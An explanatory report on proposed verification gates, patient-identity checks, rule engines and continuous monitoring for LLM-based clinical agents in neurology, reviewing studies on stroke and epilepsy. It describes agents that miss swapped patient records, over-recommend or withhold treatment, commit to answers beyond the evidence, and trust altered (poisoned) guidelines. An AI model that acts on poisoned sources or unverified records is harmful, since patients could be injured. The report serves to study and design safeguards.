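# Verification gates and continuous monitoring for neurological AI agents

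## What neurological AI agents do and why checks are proposed

A neurological AI agent is a software system that helps care for patients with conditions of the brain and nerves, such as stroke, epilepsy and dementia. It is built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent plans a series of steps, calls other software as it goes (a search of the hospital record, a dose calculator, a program that measures scans) and can write to the record itself. It may then propose a therapy, a dose, or withholding treatment for a particular patient. An error can injure the patient, so researchers have asked for checks between the agent and the treatment, and for continued monitoring after a hospital starts using the system.

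*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a medical agent by six functions: perception, reasoning, planning, memory, tool use, and revising its estimate of the patient's condition after each action. The agent must infer the condition from incomplete scans, notes and test results because it cannot observe the disease directly.

### One stroke patient, from record to order

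Suppose that an ambulance brings a 71-year-old woman to an emergency department. Her right arm went weak ninety minutes ago and her speech is slurred. A note from last year lists an anticoagulant, a blood-thinning drug, and a later note records that her doctor stopped it. A scan shows no bleeding in the brain. That leaves thrombolysis as an option: a drug, usually tissue plasminogen activator (tPA), that dissolves the clot but can also cause bleeding. With an agent in place, her care might run like this:

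1. The agent opens her record and collects the time of onset, the severity score, the scan report, the laboratory values and the list of medications.
2. It compares these with the guideline's criteria and contraindications.
3. It proposes thrombolysis, with a dose and a short explanation.
4. A clinician examines her, reads the proposal, and accepts or rejects it.
5. The clinician, or the agent if the hospital allows it, enters the order, and a nurse gives the drug.

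The patient is invented, but researchers already give these tasks to language models. *Systematic Review of Large Language Models and Natural Language Processing* (2026) covers several systems that use radiology reports and severity scores to judge eligibility for thrombolysis, look for contraindications or recommend a treatment.

A verification gate is a check that a proposed recommendation or action must pass before it takes effect. One gate could sit before step 1 and confirm that the open record belongs to this woman. Another could sit after step 3 and compare the proposal with her medications and laboratory values. The clinician's review at step 4 is also a gate, if the clinician is actually able to reject the proposal. Every gate checks one patient's case before treatment and can stop the drug from reaching her.

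Monitoring covers many patients after the hospital has deployed the agent. The hospital might track how often the agent proposes thrombolysis, how often clinicians reject the proposal, and how many treated patients bleed. A change in these numbers could be a sign that a software update or a new mix of patients has made the agent worse. The warning will usually come too late to help the woman in the example, but it protects later patients.

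An audit examines the gates and the monitoring themselves. Auditors sample past cases, including some that a gate let through and some that it blocked, work out the right answer for each, and count the mistakes. Suppose a gate had stopped the woman's thrombolysis because of last year's anticoagulant note. The block would have looked correct that day, and only someone who went back to the record would find that she had missed a treatment she should have had.

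### How far agents act alone today

In today's clinics, a person still handles step 4. Zhu and colleagues describe a scale of autonomy for agents. At the low end, agents make suggestions for a clinician to confirm. Further up, they divide up a task and call tools under a clinician's review. At the top, they run a whole workflow and call a human only for exceptions. Zhu and colleagues know of no current system that fully reaches the top.

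Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States between August and December 2025 and found no fully autonomous system in clinical use. One interviewee described current systems as "0% autonomous". The clearest neurological example was an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, implanted electrodes that treat disorders such as Parkinson's disease. It cut the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, and the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. The interviewees disagreed about what "agentic" means. Developers tended to mean planning and tool use, while clinicians often meant automating a fixed workflow. The sample was small, and the researchers found some interviewees by referral. However, Grammenos, Vrahatis and colleagues (2026),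 in *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management*, also describe the use of agents in neurodegenerative disease as exploratory, and expect a human to approve any proposed change of medication.

Many stroke centers use narrower software every day. *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Digital Technologies Across the Stroke Continuum* (2026) names Brainomix e-Stroke, RAPID and Viz.ai, which process CT scans within minutes and return measurements that help doctors decide whom to treat or transfer.

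AI agents can technically do much more in medicine than they are permitted to do. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, an agent that takes a history by chat, orders tests, prescribes drugs and schedules surgery in a sandbox, a sealed test version of a record system. MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 emergency cases, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians with the same information. None of the eight conditions in the test was neurological (they included appendicitis, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism), so the result is evidence of what agents can do in general but doesn't show how well they handle strokes and seizures.

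### Why neurology is demanding

Neurological emergencies leave little time for checks. Status epilepticus is a seizure that lasts five minutes or more, or seizures that recur without recovery in between. *Treatment Response in Pediatric Patients with Status Epilepticus* describes the American Epilepsy Society's timetable, under which a patient should get a benzodiazepine within 5 to 10 minutes, another antiseizure drug within 20 to 40, and a general anesthetic after 60. A verification gate that took ten minutes would use all the time allowed for the benzodiazepine.

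Mistakes are also hard to undo. Thrombolysis in the wrong patient can cause a brain hemorrhage, and needless radiotherapy can destroy healthy brain tissue. But a stroke patient who wrongly goes without thrombolysis may also lose function permanently, so a gate that blocks whenever there is doubt is not a safe default.

Then there is the kind of evidence that neurologists work from. Ge, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Modern generative large language models in epilepsy care*, point out that many key decisions in epilepsy depend on the patient's history and on descriptions of what the seizure looked like, most of it in free text. In dementia, Breithaupt, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence in ADRD*, add that short appointments leave histories incomplete, and an agent cannot read what nobody wrote down. (They also call for continuous monitoring against clinically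 meaningful outcomes, partly to catch drift, the gradual change in a system's performance over time.)

In *GPT-4 as a Clinical Decision Support Tool in Ischemic Stroke Management*, Shmilovitch, Katson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to score whether each of 100 stroke patients should have treatment, and compared the scores with a stroke specialist's decisions. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a patient the specialist would treat gets a higher score than one the specialist would not; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.85 with the full record and 0.72 without the narrative of how the patient presented. This is a difficulty for gates, because a fixed rule can compare a platelet count with a limit but can check much less when the decision depends on the narrative.

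Ford et al. (2025), in *Can artificial intelligence diagnose seizures based on patients' descriptions?*, asked GPT-4 to judge from patients' own accounts of their attacks whether these were epileptic seizures or functional seizures, which resemble epilepsy but have a different cause. GPT-4's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two groups, was 57%, and 64% after one worked example. Experienced neurologists also found the task hard, reaching 71%.

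Clinicians also make errors in emergencies. *Improving emergency management of status epilepticus* (2026) cites a systematic review in which antiseizure drugs were given late or incorrectly in up to 60% of cases, and an Italian study that found 63% adherence to guidelines. An agent with a visible error rate might still improve on this, so it has to be compared with the care patients get now.

### The review that called for gates

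In *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, a systematic review that appeared as a preprint in February 2026, Gorenshtein, Shihada and colleagues concluded that safe use of neurological agents will require verification gates before treatment recommendations, deterministic checks on patient identifiers before the agent starts to reason, and continuous monitoring. Deterministic checks apply fixed rules and don't use a language model.

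The reviewers selected 36 studies from 5,626 records. Thirteen were simulations or feasibility studies, 17 used past clinical data, and 6 counted as prospective. The reviewers rated all 36 at high risk of bias, mainly because the studies used cases from single hospitals, fewer than 100 patients, or invented vignettes. Only three studies used several cooperating agents, so most of the evidence concerns a model that answers a prompt. The failures described below are therefore those of the language model that would sit inside an agent. The reviewers had to look outside neurology for failures specific to agents, and cited an experiment in which agents wrote accurate codes into the wrong patients' records.

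Seven of the studies acknowledged hallucination (plausible but false statements), and some documented made-up citations in material for patients. Gorenshtein and colleagues see retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model first fetches documents and then answers from them, as a remedy. They report that RAG systems with cited sources made no unverifiable claims, citing a study of five cases.

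GPT-4 overdiagnosed epilepsy in one study by Brigo and colleagues, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 26.7%. It identified everyone who had the condition but correctly ruled it out in only about a quarter of those who did not. The reviewers classify this as poor calibration, although calibration usually means that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In other studies in the same category, models ordered too many tests or treated inactive conditions as current contraindications. The old anticoagulant note could lead an agent to make the second error with the woman in the example.

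The epilepsy figure comes from only 37 written vignettes, as Ge and colleagues note. In *Can ChatGPT 4.0 Diagnose Epilepsy?* (2025), Brigo's group used the records of 597 emergency patients and found the opposite error, underdiagnosis. ChatGPT identified 38 of 216 people with epilepsy (17.6% sensitivity) and correctly ruled it out in 310 of 381 without it (81.4% specificity). A gate tuned to catch overdiagnosis would have been little use in that emergency department. Gorenshtein and colleagues list both studies in their table, but their argument that LLMs overdiagnose disease uses only the vignettes. Together, the two results suggest that the direction of error depends on the cases and the question.

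**Action bias** is a tendency to recommend intervention where restraint is as good or better. The main example is thrombolysis. Gorenshtein and colleagues write that GPT-4 over-recommended tPA in 11 of 105 cases (10.5%), but their own table gives a sample of 100. The original study by Shmilovitch and colleagues had 100 patients, and GPT-4 favored tPA against the specialist's opinion in 11 of them. That 11% understates the rate, because the specialist wanted tPA for 41 patients and GPT-4 could over-recommend it only for the other 59. Among those 59, the rate was 19%.

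GPT-4 also failed to propose tPA for 6 of the 41. The choice of reference matters a good deal, because the hospital actually gave tPA to 48 patients, and GPT-4 proposed it for 46 if all the published counts use the same cut-off score. After reading GPT-4's reasoning in the 20 cases where the two disagreed about whether to treat at all, the specialist preferred GPT-4's answer in 3 and found it acceptable in 2 more. Some of the 11 "over-recommendations" may therefore be defensible, but nobody can tell how many from one expert's view.

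The radiotherapy evidence has the same complication. In *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy*, Tini, Novi and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4 on 101 real tumor cases. Its recommendations differed from those of the hospital's tumor board in 24 cases, and in 18 of those it proposed radiotherapy when the board had not. But in the 61 cases with clear guidelines, it departed from the guidelines 14 times, each time by failing to propose radiotherapy. The two results differ partly because the board itself often left out radiotherapy that the guidelines recommended. Action bias seems real in gray-zone cases, where experts preferred to watch and wait, but a gate that checked only for overtreatment would miss those 14 omissions.

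When Acır and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict stroke severity on day 7, its predictions barely correlated with the outcome (r = 0.054). The correlation rose to 0.513 when they combined GPT-4 with a conventional statistical model. The combined predictions still explained only about a quarter of the variation between patients.

GPT-4 located strokes in the cerebellum less reliably than strokes higher in the brain, and did badly at tracing seizures to rarer sites of origin. *Clinical Value of ChatGPT for Epilepsy Presurgical Decision-Making* (2025) compared GPT-4 with five epilepsy specialists on seizures. GPT-4 identified 12% of the cases that began in the cingulate cortex, a region deep in the midline, while the specialists ranged from 0 to 50%. For the insula, another deep region that the reviewers count as a failure, it identified 56% without worked examples and 22% with them, against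 44 to 67% for the specialists. In the frontal and temporal lobes it did as well as the specialists or better. Rare sites are hard for everybody, so a human reviewer may not be able to correct the agent's errors there.

### Problems in the review itself

The preprint contains several errors. The legend of its first figure describes a different review, with 3,166 records and 21 included studies. One row of its main table has a drafting note instead of a result. For the same study, on classifying brain tumors, the accuracy without RAG is 22% in the text but 0% in another table. According to the text, stroke research has no prospective studies, but the table marks one, on patient education, which would bring the total number of prospective studies to seven.

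A more serious problem is that Gorenshtein and colleagues claim all six prospective studies used enhanced architectures, meaning RAG, multiple agents or similar additions, but their own table lists RAG for only one, a randomized trial of AI-drafted nerve and muscle test reports. Tini and colleagues typed a standard question into the ordinary ChatGPT interface. Gorenshtein and colleagues take the supposed pattern as a sign that plain prompting may never be enough for clinical use. The term "prospective" is also generous, since Brigo's study used vignettes, another used hypothetical prompts about status epilepticus, and a third graded answers to 30 questions about migraine.

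The evidence for enhanced architectures has other weaknesses. One of the gains, from 55% to 86% on difficult diagnoses, is the difference between neurologists and a RAG system, so it doesn't measure what RAG adds to a model. Both gains from multi-agent systems (62.6% to 92.2% on nerve and muscle tests, and 69.5% to 89.2% on board-style questions) come from studies that the review's lead author co-wrote.

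The call for gates may still be right, but it is only a proposal. Gorenshtein and colleagues did not test a gate or measure how many errors one would stop or how many good recommendations it would block.

### Newer results

Most of the 36 studies used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or other models of that period, which developers have since replaced, so their error rates are a poor guide to the systems a hospital would install today. But a newer model is not necessarily better at every task. In the status epilepticus study, GPT-4o followed the guidelines more closely than GPT-5 did.

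*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for stroke care. The system summarizes the case, takes the model through four diagnostic steps that specialists derived from guidelines, and then makes it choose from a fixed list: thrombolysis, mechanical removal of the clot, standard medical therapy, or a condition other than ischemic stroke. In the largest set of cases, 1,055 patients from one hospital, accuracy rose from 55–74%, depending on the model, to 69–85%. On average, the share of cases with hallucinations fell from 33.6% to 20.6%, and the share with omissions fell from 38.5% to 24.5%. In a separate test, 12 physicians made correct treatment decisions 73.1% of the time without the system and 88.6% with it.

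Despite these large gains, hallucinations remain in one case out of five. Most of the models were open ones from 2024 and 2025, so a current model might do better. Yan and colleagues also supplied each case as a prepared paragraph, so the system did not have to find the right facts in a live record. The menu limits the form of the answer, but no step in the design blocks a wrong choice from it.

Commercial tools also made frequent errors on real cases. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Stroke Management* (2026) tested ChatGPT, DoximityGPT and OpenEvidence on 25 stroke scenarios in autumn 2025. The tools correctly identified the mechanism of the stroke, which matters for preventing another one, in 60 to 76% of cases.

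Results in epilepsy are more encouraging, though the task is narrower. Ge and colleagues describe a study of 110 patients in which several models, including GPT-5, read Hebrew clinic notes and voted on who might be a candidate for surgery. The vote identified every eligible patient, with a specificity of 96%, and 13 of the 29 eligible patients had never been considered for surgery before. In another project, one hospital ran a language model for 12 months to rank 310 patients. Specialists reviewed the 15 with the highest scores, and 8 met the criteria for a surgical evaluation. The reviewers still found hallucinations, omissions and errors copied forward from old notes. Both systems select patients for a specialist to assess, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary review, whereas in the stroke example it could cause a brain hemorrhage.

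Work on the checks is at an earlier stage. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Uncertainty-Aware and Abstention-Enabled Acute Ischemic Stroke* (2026) proposes a stroke-imaging agent that declines to answer when it is too uncertain. The paper illustrates the idea on representative cases but does not measure how often the agent would abstain correctly. In October 2026, Rubiera, Bendszus and colleagues published *Real-time prospective (shadow mode) validation of an AI-based clinical decision support system*, the protocol for a trial that will run stroke software silently on live cases. The software predicts how well a patient will function after three months.

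## Checking patient identity and source data before the agent reasons

The first gate in the stroke example confirms that the open record belongs to the patient in the bed. It guards against misbinding, or attaching correct clinical information to the wrong patient or record. Suppose a man arrives with a stroke, and another patient in the hospital has the same name. The agent fetches the other man's medication list and blood results, finds no anticoagulant and a normal platelet count, and proposes thrombolysis. The proposal fits the data the agent read, but the man with the stroke took an anticoagulant that morning.

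A later check on the clinical content can't catch this, because the proposal agrees with the data. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, gives the general reason. Ghafouri paired correct agent runs with copies that contained one inserted error, and asked language models to review both. The score was

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

where n is the number of pairs, b₁₀ counts the pairs in which the reviewer flagged only the faulty run, and b₀₁ counts those in which it flagged only the correct one. If an error changes nothing that the reviewer sees, the reviewer gets the same input twice and Δ averages zero, however good the model is. When reviewers saw only the task and the final answer, Δ was −0.01 for errors that left the answer unchanged.

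Reviewers did far better when they could see who the correct patient was. In 60 of the faulty runs, the agent had used another real patient's record number. The task named the correct patient, and the reviewers had the full log. Six language models caught 98% of these errors on average, and a rule-based checker caught all 60.

Misbinding, or matching a patient to the wrong record, predates AI. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient in cardiac arrest whom staff allowed to die because they had opened someone else's record, which contained a do-not-resuscitate order. An agent can also carry an early identity error into every later action, as the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out.

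### The tampering experiment

Gorenshtein and colleagues cited an October 2025 experiment on wrong-patient errors, *Clinical Agents Don't Care*. It used real emergency department visits from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. The agents were told to copy diagnosis codes from the header of each visit into the patient's record, using one tool to extract a code and another to store it. They could record "UNKNOWN" or abstain if they were unsure.

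Each agent received ten visits at a time. In the clean batch, all ten belonged to the same patient. In each of the other three batches, the researchers altered one visit by swapping its whole header for another patient's, changing one digit of the medical record number, or shifting the age. Six models made 1.2 million tool calls in all.

GPT-4.1 marked the swapped header as UNKNOWN in 17.4% of runs and never caught the changed digit or the shifted age. GPT-4.1-nano detected 4.4% of swapped headers and under 1% of the subtler changes. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, although it gave no response in 12.6% of cases. The other models rarely abstained.

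Each altered visit came with nine unaltered ones, so comparing record numbers would have revealed every swapped header and changed digit. Age is a weaker test than date of birth because it changes between visits. A one-digit difference can also be a typing error in the right patient's record, in which case storing the code does no harm. But the agent could not determine this, and it could have recorded UNKNOWN instead.

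These models are now old. Klang and colleagues published a journal version of the study in 2026, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current models. The closest test is *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which inserted faults into the tools of a simulated hospital record. In 104 of 806 faults, the agent asked for one patient's results and the system returned another's. Agents failed in 32 to 68% of the faulty runs on tasks they could complete without a fault. That range combines patient mismatches with stale values, time-outs and other faults, and the agents ran on small open models.

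*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol. But ordinary software checked patient consistency in every version of the experiment, so the results can't show whether the models would have noticed a mismatch unaided. Current models may well be better at noticing mismatches, but a hospital doesn't need to know that before adding a software check, because comparing two identifiers takes almost no time and gives the same result whichever model the hospital installs.

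### An identity check outside the model

A deterministic identity check could work like this:

1. Before the agent starts, hospital software takes the patient's record number and date of birth from a source that the agent cannot change, such as a scan of the wristband. It stores them outside the model.
2. The software looks up the record number and obtains the internal ID that the record system uses. If it finds no match or several, it stops.
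3. Each time the agent reads data, the software compares the record number and date of birth attached to the data with the stored ones. Data that fail the comparison never reach the model.
4. The software repeats the comparison before the agent writes an order or a note, and shows the name and date of birth to the clinician for confirmation.
5. On any mismatch it stops the agent, logs the event and reports which field differed.

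Hospitals usually check at least two patient identifiers. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, requires this, and Ghafouri modeled the wrong-patient errors on that requirement.

Agents sometimes get step 2 wrong. *GRASP* (2026), a paper on agents that write and revise their own instructions, includes an instruction to treat the record number as a search key. Without it, an agent may request laboratory results before the patient lookup has returned, or use the raw record number where the system expects the internal ID.

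Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, built working rules of this kind. They used language models to translate a written policy into Cedar, a language for access rules. A separate program then applies the rules to permit or forbid each of the agent's tool calls. If a search returns several patients, one rule blocks all other calls until the agent has narrowed the results to one. Another forbids any call about a second patient in the same session. If the checking program fails, the action is blocked.

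The rule against a second patient treats the first patient the agent looked up as the right one. If that lookup was wrong, the rule blocks the correction, so the identity in step 1 has to come from outside the agent. Even a wristband scan can fail, because staff sometimes scan a copy of the wristband away from the bedside, as Weatherford and colleagues note.

Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through their rules. The rule against switching patients fired 50 times, and the rule requiring the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation fired 416 times. The full set, which also covers problems such as duplicate orders and backdating, blocked 94 to 100% of the runs that tried to write to the record. They measured how much of the policy the rules covered, but not whether an agent could still do its job under them.

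A simpler option is to tell the agent to check identity itself. Zhan and colleagues gave agents a checklist for verifying the patient, the evidence and the result of each write. They compared it with MedGuard, software that runs such checks automatically between the agent and its tools. Across all types of fault, MedGuard beat the checklist by 14 to 19 percentage points in three of four models, with no clear difference in the fourth. It had no clear advantage on a separate set of 100 questions that only required reading records. Enforcing checks outside the model probably helps, but the evidence is narrow because Zhan, Mondl and Ghafouri all built on MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record with 100 patients.

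The limit of one patient per session resembles earlier advice in the SAFER Guides, a set of US recommendations for safe electronic records, which once recommended that hospitals let clinicians open only one patient's record at a time. Weatherford and colleagues removed that advice in the latest revision because a randomized trial and later studies found that it did not reduce wrong-patient errors. Some clinicians had borrowed colleagues' logins to get around it. The rule for agents is stricter because it compares every request with a fixed identity, so it might reduce these errors. But it would hinder legitimate work across many patients, such as the ranking of 310 people for epilepsy surgery.

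### What a check digit catches

The SAFER Guides also recommend check digits in record numbers, though they rate the evidence for them as only medium. A check digit is an extra digit that a computer calculates from the others. In one common method, the computer multiplies each digit by a weight and picks the check digit that makes the sum of the results divisible by 11.

For the number 482913 with the weights 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, the products are 28, 48, 10, 36, 3 and 6, which add up to 131. The next multiple of 11 is 132, so the check digit is 1 and the full number is 4829131.

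If the 9 becomes a 4, its product falls from 36 to 16 and the total falls from 132 to 112, which is not divisible by 11. The software therefore rejects the number without looking anyone up. It would also catch any other single changed digit, because the total changes by the digit's weight times the difference between the old and new digits. The weight and the difference are both smaller than 11, which is prime, so their product is never a multiple of 11.

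The number 4729161 also gives a total of 132, so the software accepts it even if it belongs to another patient. About one in eleven random seven-digit numbers would pass. The check digit can't detect a swapped header, which carries a real patient's number, or a shifted age. GPT-4.1 missed the swapped header in more than 80% of runs. Checking against the stored record number and date of birth catches both a swapped header and a wrong but valid number.

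Neither method helps if a nurse puts another patient's label on a blood sample, because the result arrives with that patient's correct number and date of birth but comes from someone else's blood.

### Time, laboratory values, medication and guidelines

The right patient's record can still contain old or incomplete data. Gorenshtein and colleagues give no rules for checking clinical data, so the stroke and epilepsy rules below are only illustrations.

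The time limit for thrombolysis runs from when the patient was last known to be well, which may be hours before anyone noticed the symptoms. For a man who wakes at 7:00 with a weak arm, that may be when he went to bed. The check should reject a record that contains only the time of discovery, and it should recalculate the elapsed time when the clinician places the order. Suppose a patient was last known well at 8:30 and the limit is the usual four and a half hours. When the agent reads the record at 12:40, 4 hours and 10 minutes have passed and the case is within the limit. When the clinician places the order at 13:05, 4 hours and 35 minutes have passed and the check fails. A failed check should send the case to a specialist, because brain imaging can justify later treatment in some patients. For status epilepticus, the software needs the time the seizure began and the time and dose of any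 benzodiazepine the ambulance crew gave.

A laboratory value needs a unit, a final status and the time of the blood draw, which may be much earlier than when the result appeared in the record. An antiseizure drug level also needs the time of the last dose, because the level rises after each dose and then falls. MedGuard accepts only final, amended or corrected results, and reads every page of a long list so that it doesn't miss newer results.

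The software should also confirm that the agent retrieved the data behind its decision. Ghafouri deleted the required laboratory lookup from 38 runs and left the order in place. MedAgentBench's own grader passed all 38, but the rule-based checker, which examined the steps, flagged them all. In 9 of 587 unaltered runs that the grader had passed, the agent correctly placed no order but never retrieved the result that would justify that decision.

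Recent data can be wrong too. *Dampening and Amplifying Clinical Uncertainty*, a study of childhood cancer care, sorts 61 events by the kind of information failure behind them. In 29, an important result existed in a hospital system, but the person making the decision did not have it in front of them. Another 11 were typing errors in height or weight. Requiring a recent result would help with the first kind of failure but would not catch a mistyped weight. Weight errors matter in neurology because doctors calculate doses of tPA and many seizure drugs by weight, so a further rule could compare each new weight with earlier ones.

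In two of the 61 events, the patient was taking an anticoagulant the team didn't know about, so an empty medication list doesn't prove that the patient takes nothing. For each anticoagulant, the software should require a status (active or stopped), the date of that status and, if the drug is active, the time of the last dose. For the woman in the earlier example, this would prevent last year's note from overriding the later one. If two recent entries disagree, someone has to ask the patient or the family.

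The guideline is also source data. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026) found that language models acting as agents often failed to tell authentic guidelines from altered ones. The hospital should therefore choose the guideline itself, give it a version number and a review date, and let the agent read only that copy. Before each use, software can compute the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the hash of the approved copy. Each recommendation should record the guideline version behind it. The hash doesn't show whether the guideline is still current, so a named person has to withdraw old versions. Reports need version control as well, since Eminovic and colleagues count it as an error to cite a report that the department has since corrected. These checks do not catch a current, correctly filed document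 whose content is misleading.

### When a field is missing

The agent shouldn't decide for itself whether to stop or proceed. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 real patient cases, and every system committed to an answer more often than the evidence allowed.

The choice comes down to weighing two harms. Let p be the chance that the missing value would have ruled out treatment, H the harm of treating such a patient, and D the harm of delay for a patient who should have had the drug. Proceeding is better when

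p × H < (1 − p) × D

If H is 20 times D (an invented figure), the break-even point is p = 1/21, or just under 5%. When the platelet count is missing for a patient with no sign of a bleeding disorder, p is probably well below that. US stroke guidelines have long allowed doctors to start thrombolysis before the count comes back in such patients, although they require a glucose measurement first. When anticoagulant status is unknown for a patient with an irregular heartbeat, p is probably well above the break-even point, since many such patients take anticoagulants. A single rule for all missing fields would therefore be wrong in one of these cases. Stroke specialists should set the rule for each field in advance, and the agent should list any missing data next to its proposal.

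The agent should always stop if it cannot confirm the patient's identity, but treatment does not have to stop. A patient who arrives in status epilepticus without identification needs a benzodiazepine within minutes, and the clinician can give it under the ordinary protocol without the agent. US hospitals must already have a way to assign temporary IDs to patients they cannot register normally. An agent could work under such an ID, using only the data collected since arrival and treating the medical history as unknown. When staff merge the temporary record into a permanent one, the software has to repeat the identity check because the merge adds a whole medical history.

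How the software stops a request also affects how many tasks the agent completes. In one set of tasks, MedGuard reduced harmful record changes by the model Qwen3.5-9B from 12 to none, but the number of tasks completed despite a fault fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. When there was no fault, completed tasks still fell from 125 to 69 out of 138. Zhan and colleagues traced the losses to the error messages. MedGuard had replaced detailed explanations of a bad request with a general notice that verification had failed, and the agent kept repeating the request. With another model, GPT-OSS-20B, MedGuard raised completed tasks from 519 to 726 and cut harmful changes from 62 to none. In an emergency department, a nurse who saw a message such as "date of birth does not match" or "no time last known well" could fix the problem in seconds.

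## Checking a proposed recommendation with rules and a second model

After the identity and data checks, the agent makes a proposal, which another gate can examine just before it takes effect. This gate can combine fixed rules with an LLM checker, a second language model that compares the proposal with the source documents. The rules are fast and consistent but cover only cases someone anticipated.

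The gate needs the proposal as a form, because a rule can't reliably check a paragraph. For the woman in the stroke example, the form would hold the drug, the dose, her weight, the time she was last known to be well, and a source for each fact. Eminovic and colleagues had their radiology agents label each statement with a certainty, from −3 (definitely absent) to +3 (definitely present), and a time reference such as "new" or "stable". The check could then run like this:

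1. The agent submits the form.
2. Software applies the rules, taking the values from the hospital record and not from the form.
3. If the rules find no fault, the LLM checker reads the form alongside the sources. It looks for problems that are hard to write as rules, such as a "possible" finding that has become definite, or two documents that contradict each other.
4. The gate passes the proposal, returns it to the agent with a reason, or escalates it to a clinician.

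The gate should return a proposal to the agent when the agent can fix the fault, such as a wrong dose or a missing source. It should escalate when confidence is low or when only a person can settle the matter, for example when nobody has recorded when the symptoms began. Eminovic and colleagues allowed two revisions of each blocked action, and their gate also blocked an action whenever the checker failed to respond. In an emergency, it would be better to show the clinician the unchecked proposal with a warning, because the patient may need the drug even if the software has failed.

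The checker also has to be quick. One checker that Eminovic and colleagues tried, gpt-oss-120b, took about 25 minutes per episode, which would be far too slow for a stroke.

### Thrombolysis rules for the stroke patient

The current US standard for acute ischemic stroke (AIS) is the *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With AIS* (Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026). Guideline Central's pocket version, *AHA/ASA Early Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke 2026* (2026), lists the guideline's absolute contraindications. The table applies a few rules to the woman, with invented values. Alteplase is the standard form of tPA. INR, aPTT and PT are blood-clotting tests.

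| Rule | What the record contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last known well no more than 4.5 hours ago | 1 hour 50 minutes ago | Pass |
| No bleeding on the brain scan | Final report, no bleeding | Pass |
| Glucose result available | 112 mg/dL | Pass |
| Platelets at least 100,000 per mm³ | 210,000 | Pass |
| INR at most 1.7, aPTT at most 40 s, PT at most 15 s | Results pending, no recent warfarin or heparin | Pass, check again when results arrive |
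| No direct oral anticoagulant in the past 48 hours | Anticoagulant stopped last year | Pass |
| No tumor within the brain tissue, heart-valve infection or tear in the aorta | None recorded | Pass, ask the clinician to confirm |
| Alteplase 0.9 mg/kg, at most 90 mg | 68 kg, proposed dose 61.2 mg | Pass |

A hospital's own list would also cover factors such as blood pressure and recent surgery. It would need a rule for people taking amyloid-lowering drugs for Alzheimer's disease, because the guideline advises against thrombolysis in these patients.

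The dose rule comes from the review *Stroke in Saudi Arabia*, which also gives a dose of 0.25 mg/kg for tenecteplase, a newer clot-dissolving drug. Braun, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used the same dose, with a maximum of 25 mg, in *The evaluation of Tenecteplase for the treatment of ischemic stroke (real-world data)*. At this dose, the woman would get 17 mg. If the agent named tenecteplase but calculated the alteplase dose, she would get 3.6 times the correct amount. A rule linked to the drug's name would catch this mistake.

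Some failed rules should lead to escalation rather than refusal, because an automatic refusal would make the guideline look more certain than it is. After 4.5 hours, thrombolysis can still be reasonable if imaging shows brain tissue that doctors could save, in some cases up to 24 hours after the patient was last well. Evidence is also limited for patients who took a direct oral anticoagulant within the past 48 hours. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe a national study of about 2,200 patients who received thrombolysis after recent exposure to these drugs, but only 25 were known to have taken a dose within 48 hours. Several observational studies found no extra bleeding, but doctors had chosen whom to treat.

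The gate should also check proposals to withhold treatment. In Shmilovitch and colleagues' study, GPT-4 withheld tPA against the specialist's opinion in six cases, and rules that only examine proposed drugs would have missed all six. If the agent recommends against thrombolysis, it should have to name the contraindication so the software can check whether it is in the record and still active.

### Which conditions a rule can settle

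One reason to write these rules in code, rather than have a language model read the guideline, is that medical rules often contain exceptions to exceptions. For example, clotting tests must be normal before treatment starts, but a patient who has not recently taken warfarin or heparin can start treatment before the results arrive. Treatment must then stop if the results are abnormal.

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested language models on rules with this structure from immigration, insurance and an invented spacecraft law. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 spacecraft cases right. The researchers ran the other seven ten times each, and it was wrong every time. A more detailed prompt cut wrongful rejections from seven to four but introduced 20 wrongful approvals. By April most of the original failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed.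 Current models may handle such rules well, but a hospital that tested a model in March would not have known that its behavior had changed by April.

Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells a rules engine, and none of their cases were medical. Their engine matched the written rules in all 225 scenarios, but this shows only that it followed them. If a hospital writes the wrong platelet limit into its rules, the software will apply that limit every time.

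Other conditions need judgment. Code can compare a platelet count with 100,000, but it can't determine whether a patient's symptoms are "consistent with infective endocarditis", the heart-valve infection in the table. Somebody has to decide which conditions the rules will check and which will go to the LLM checker or a clinician.

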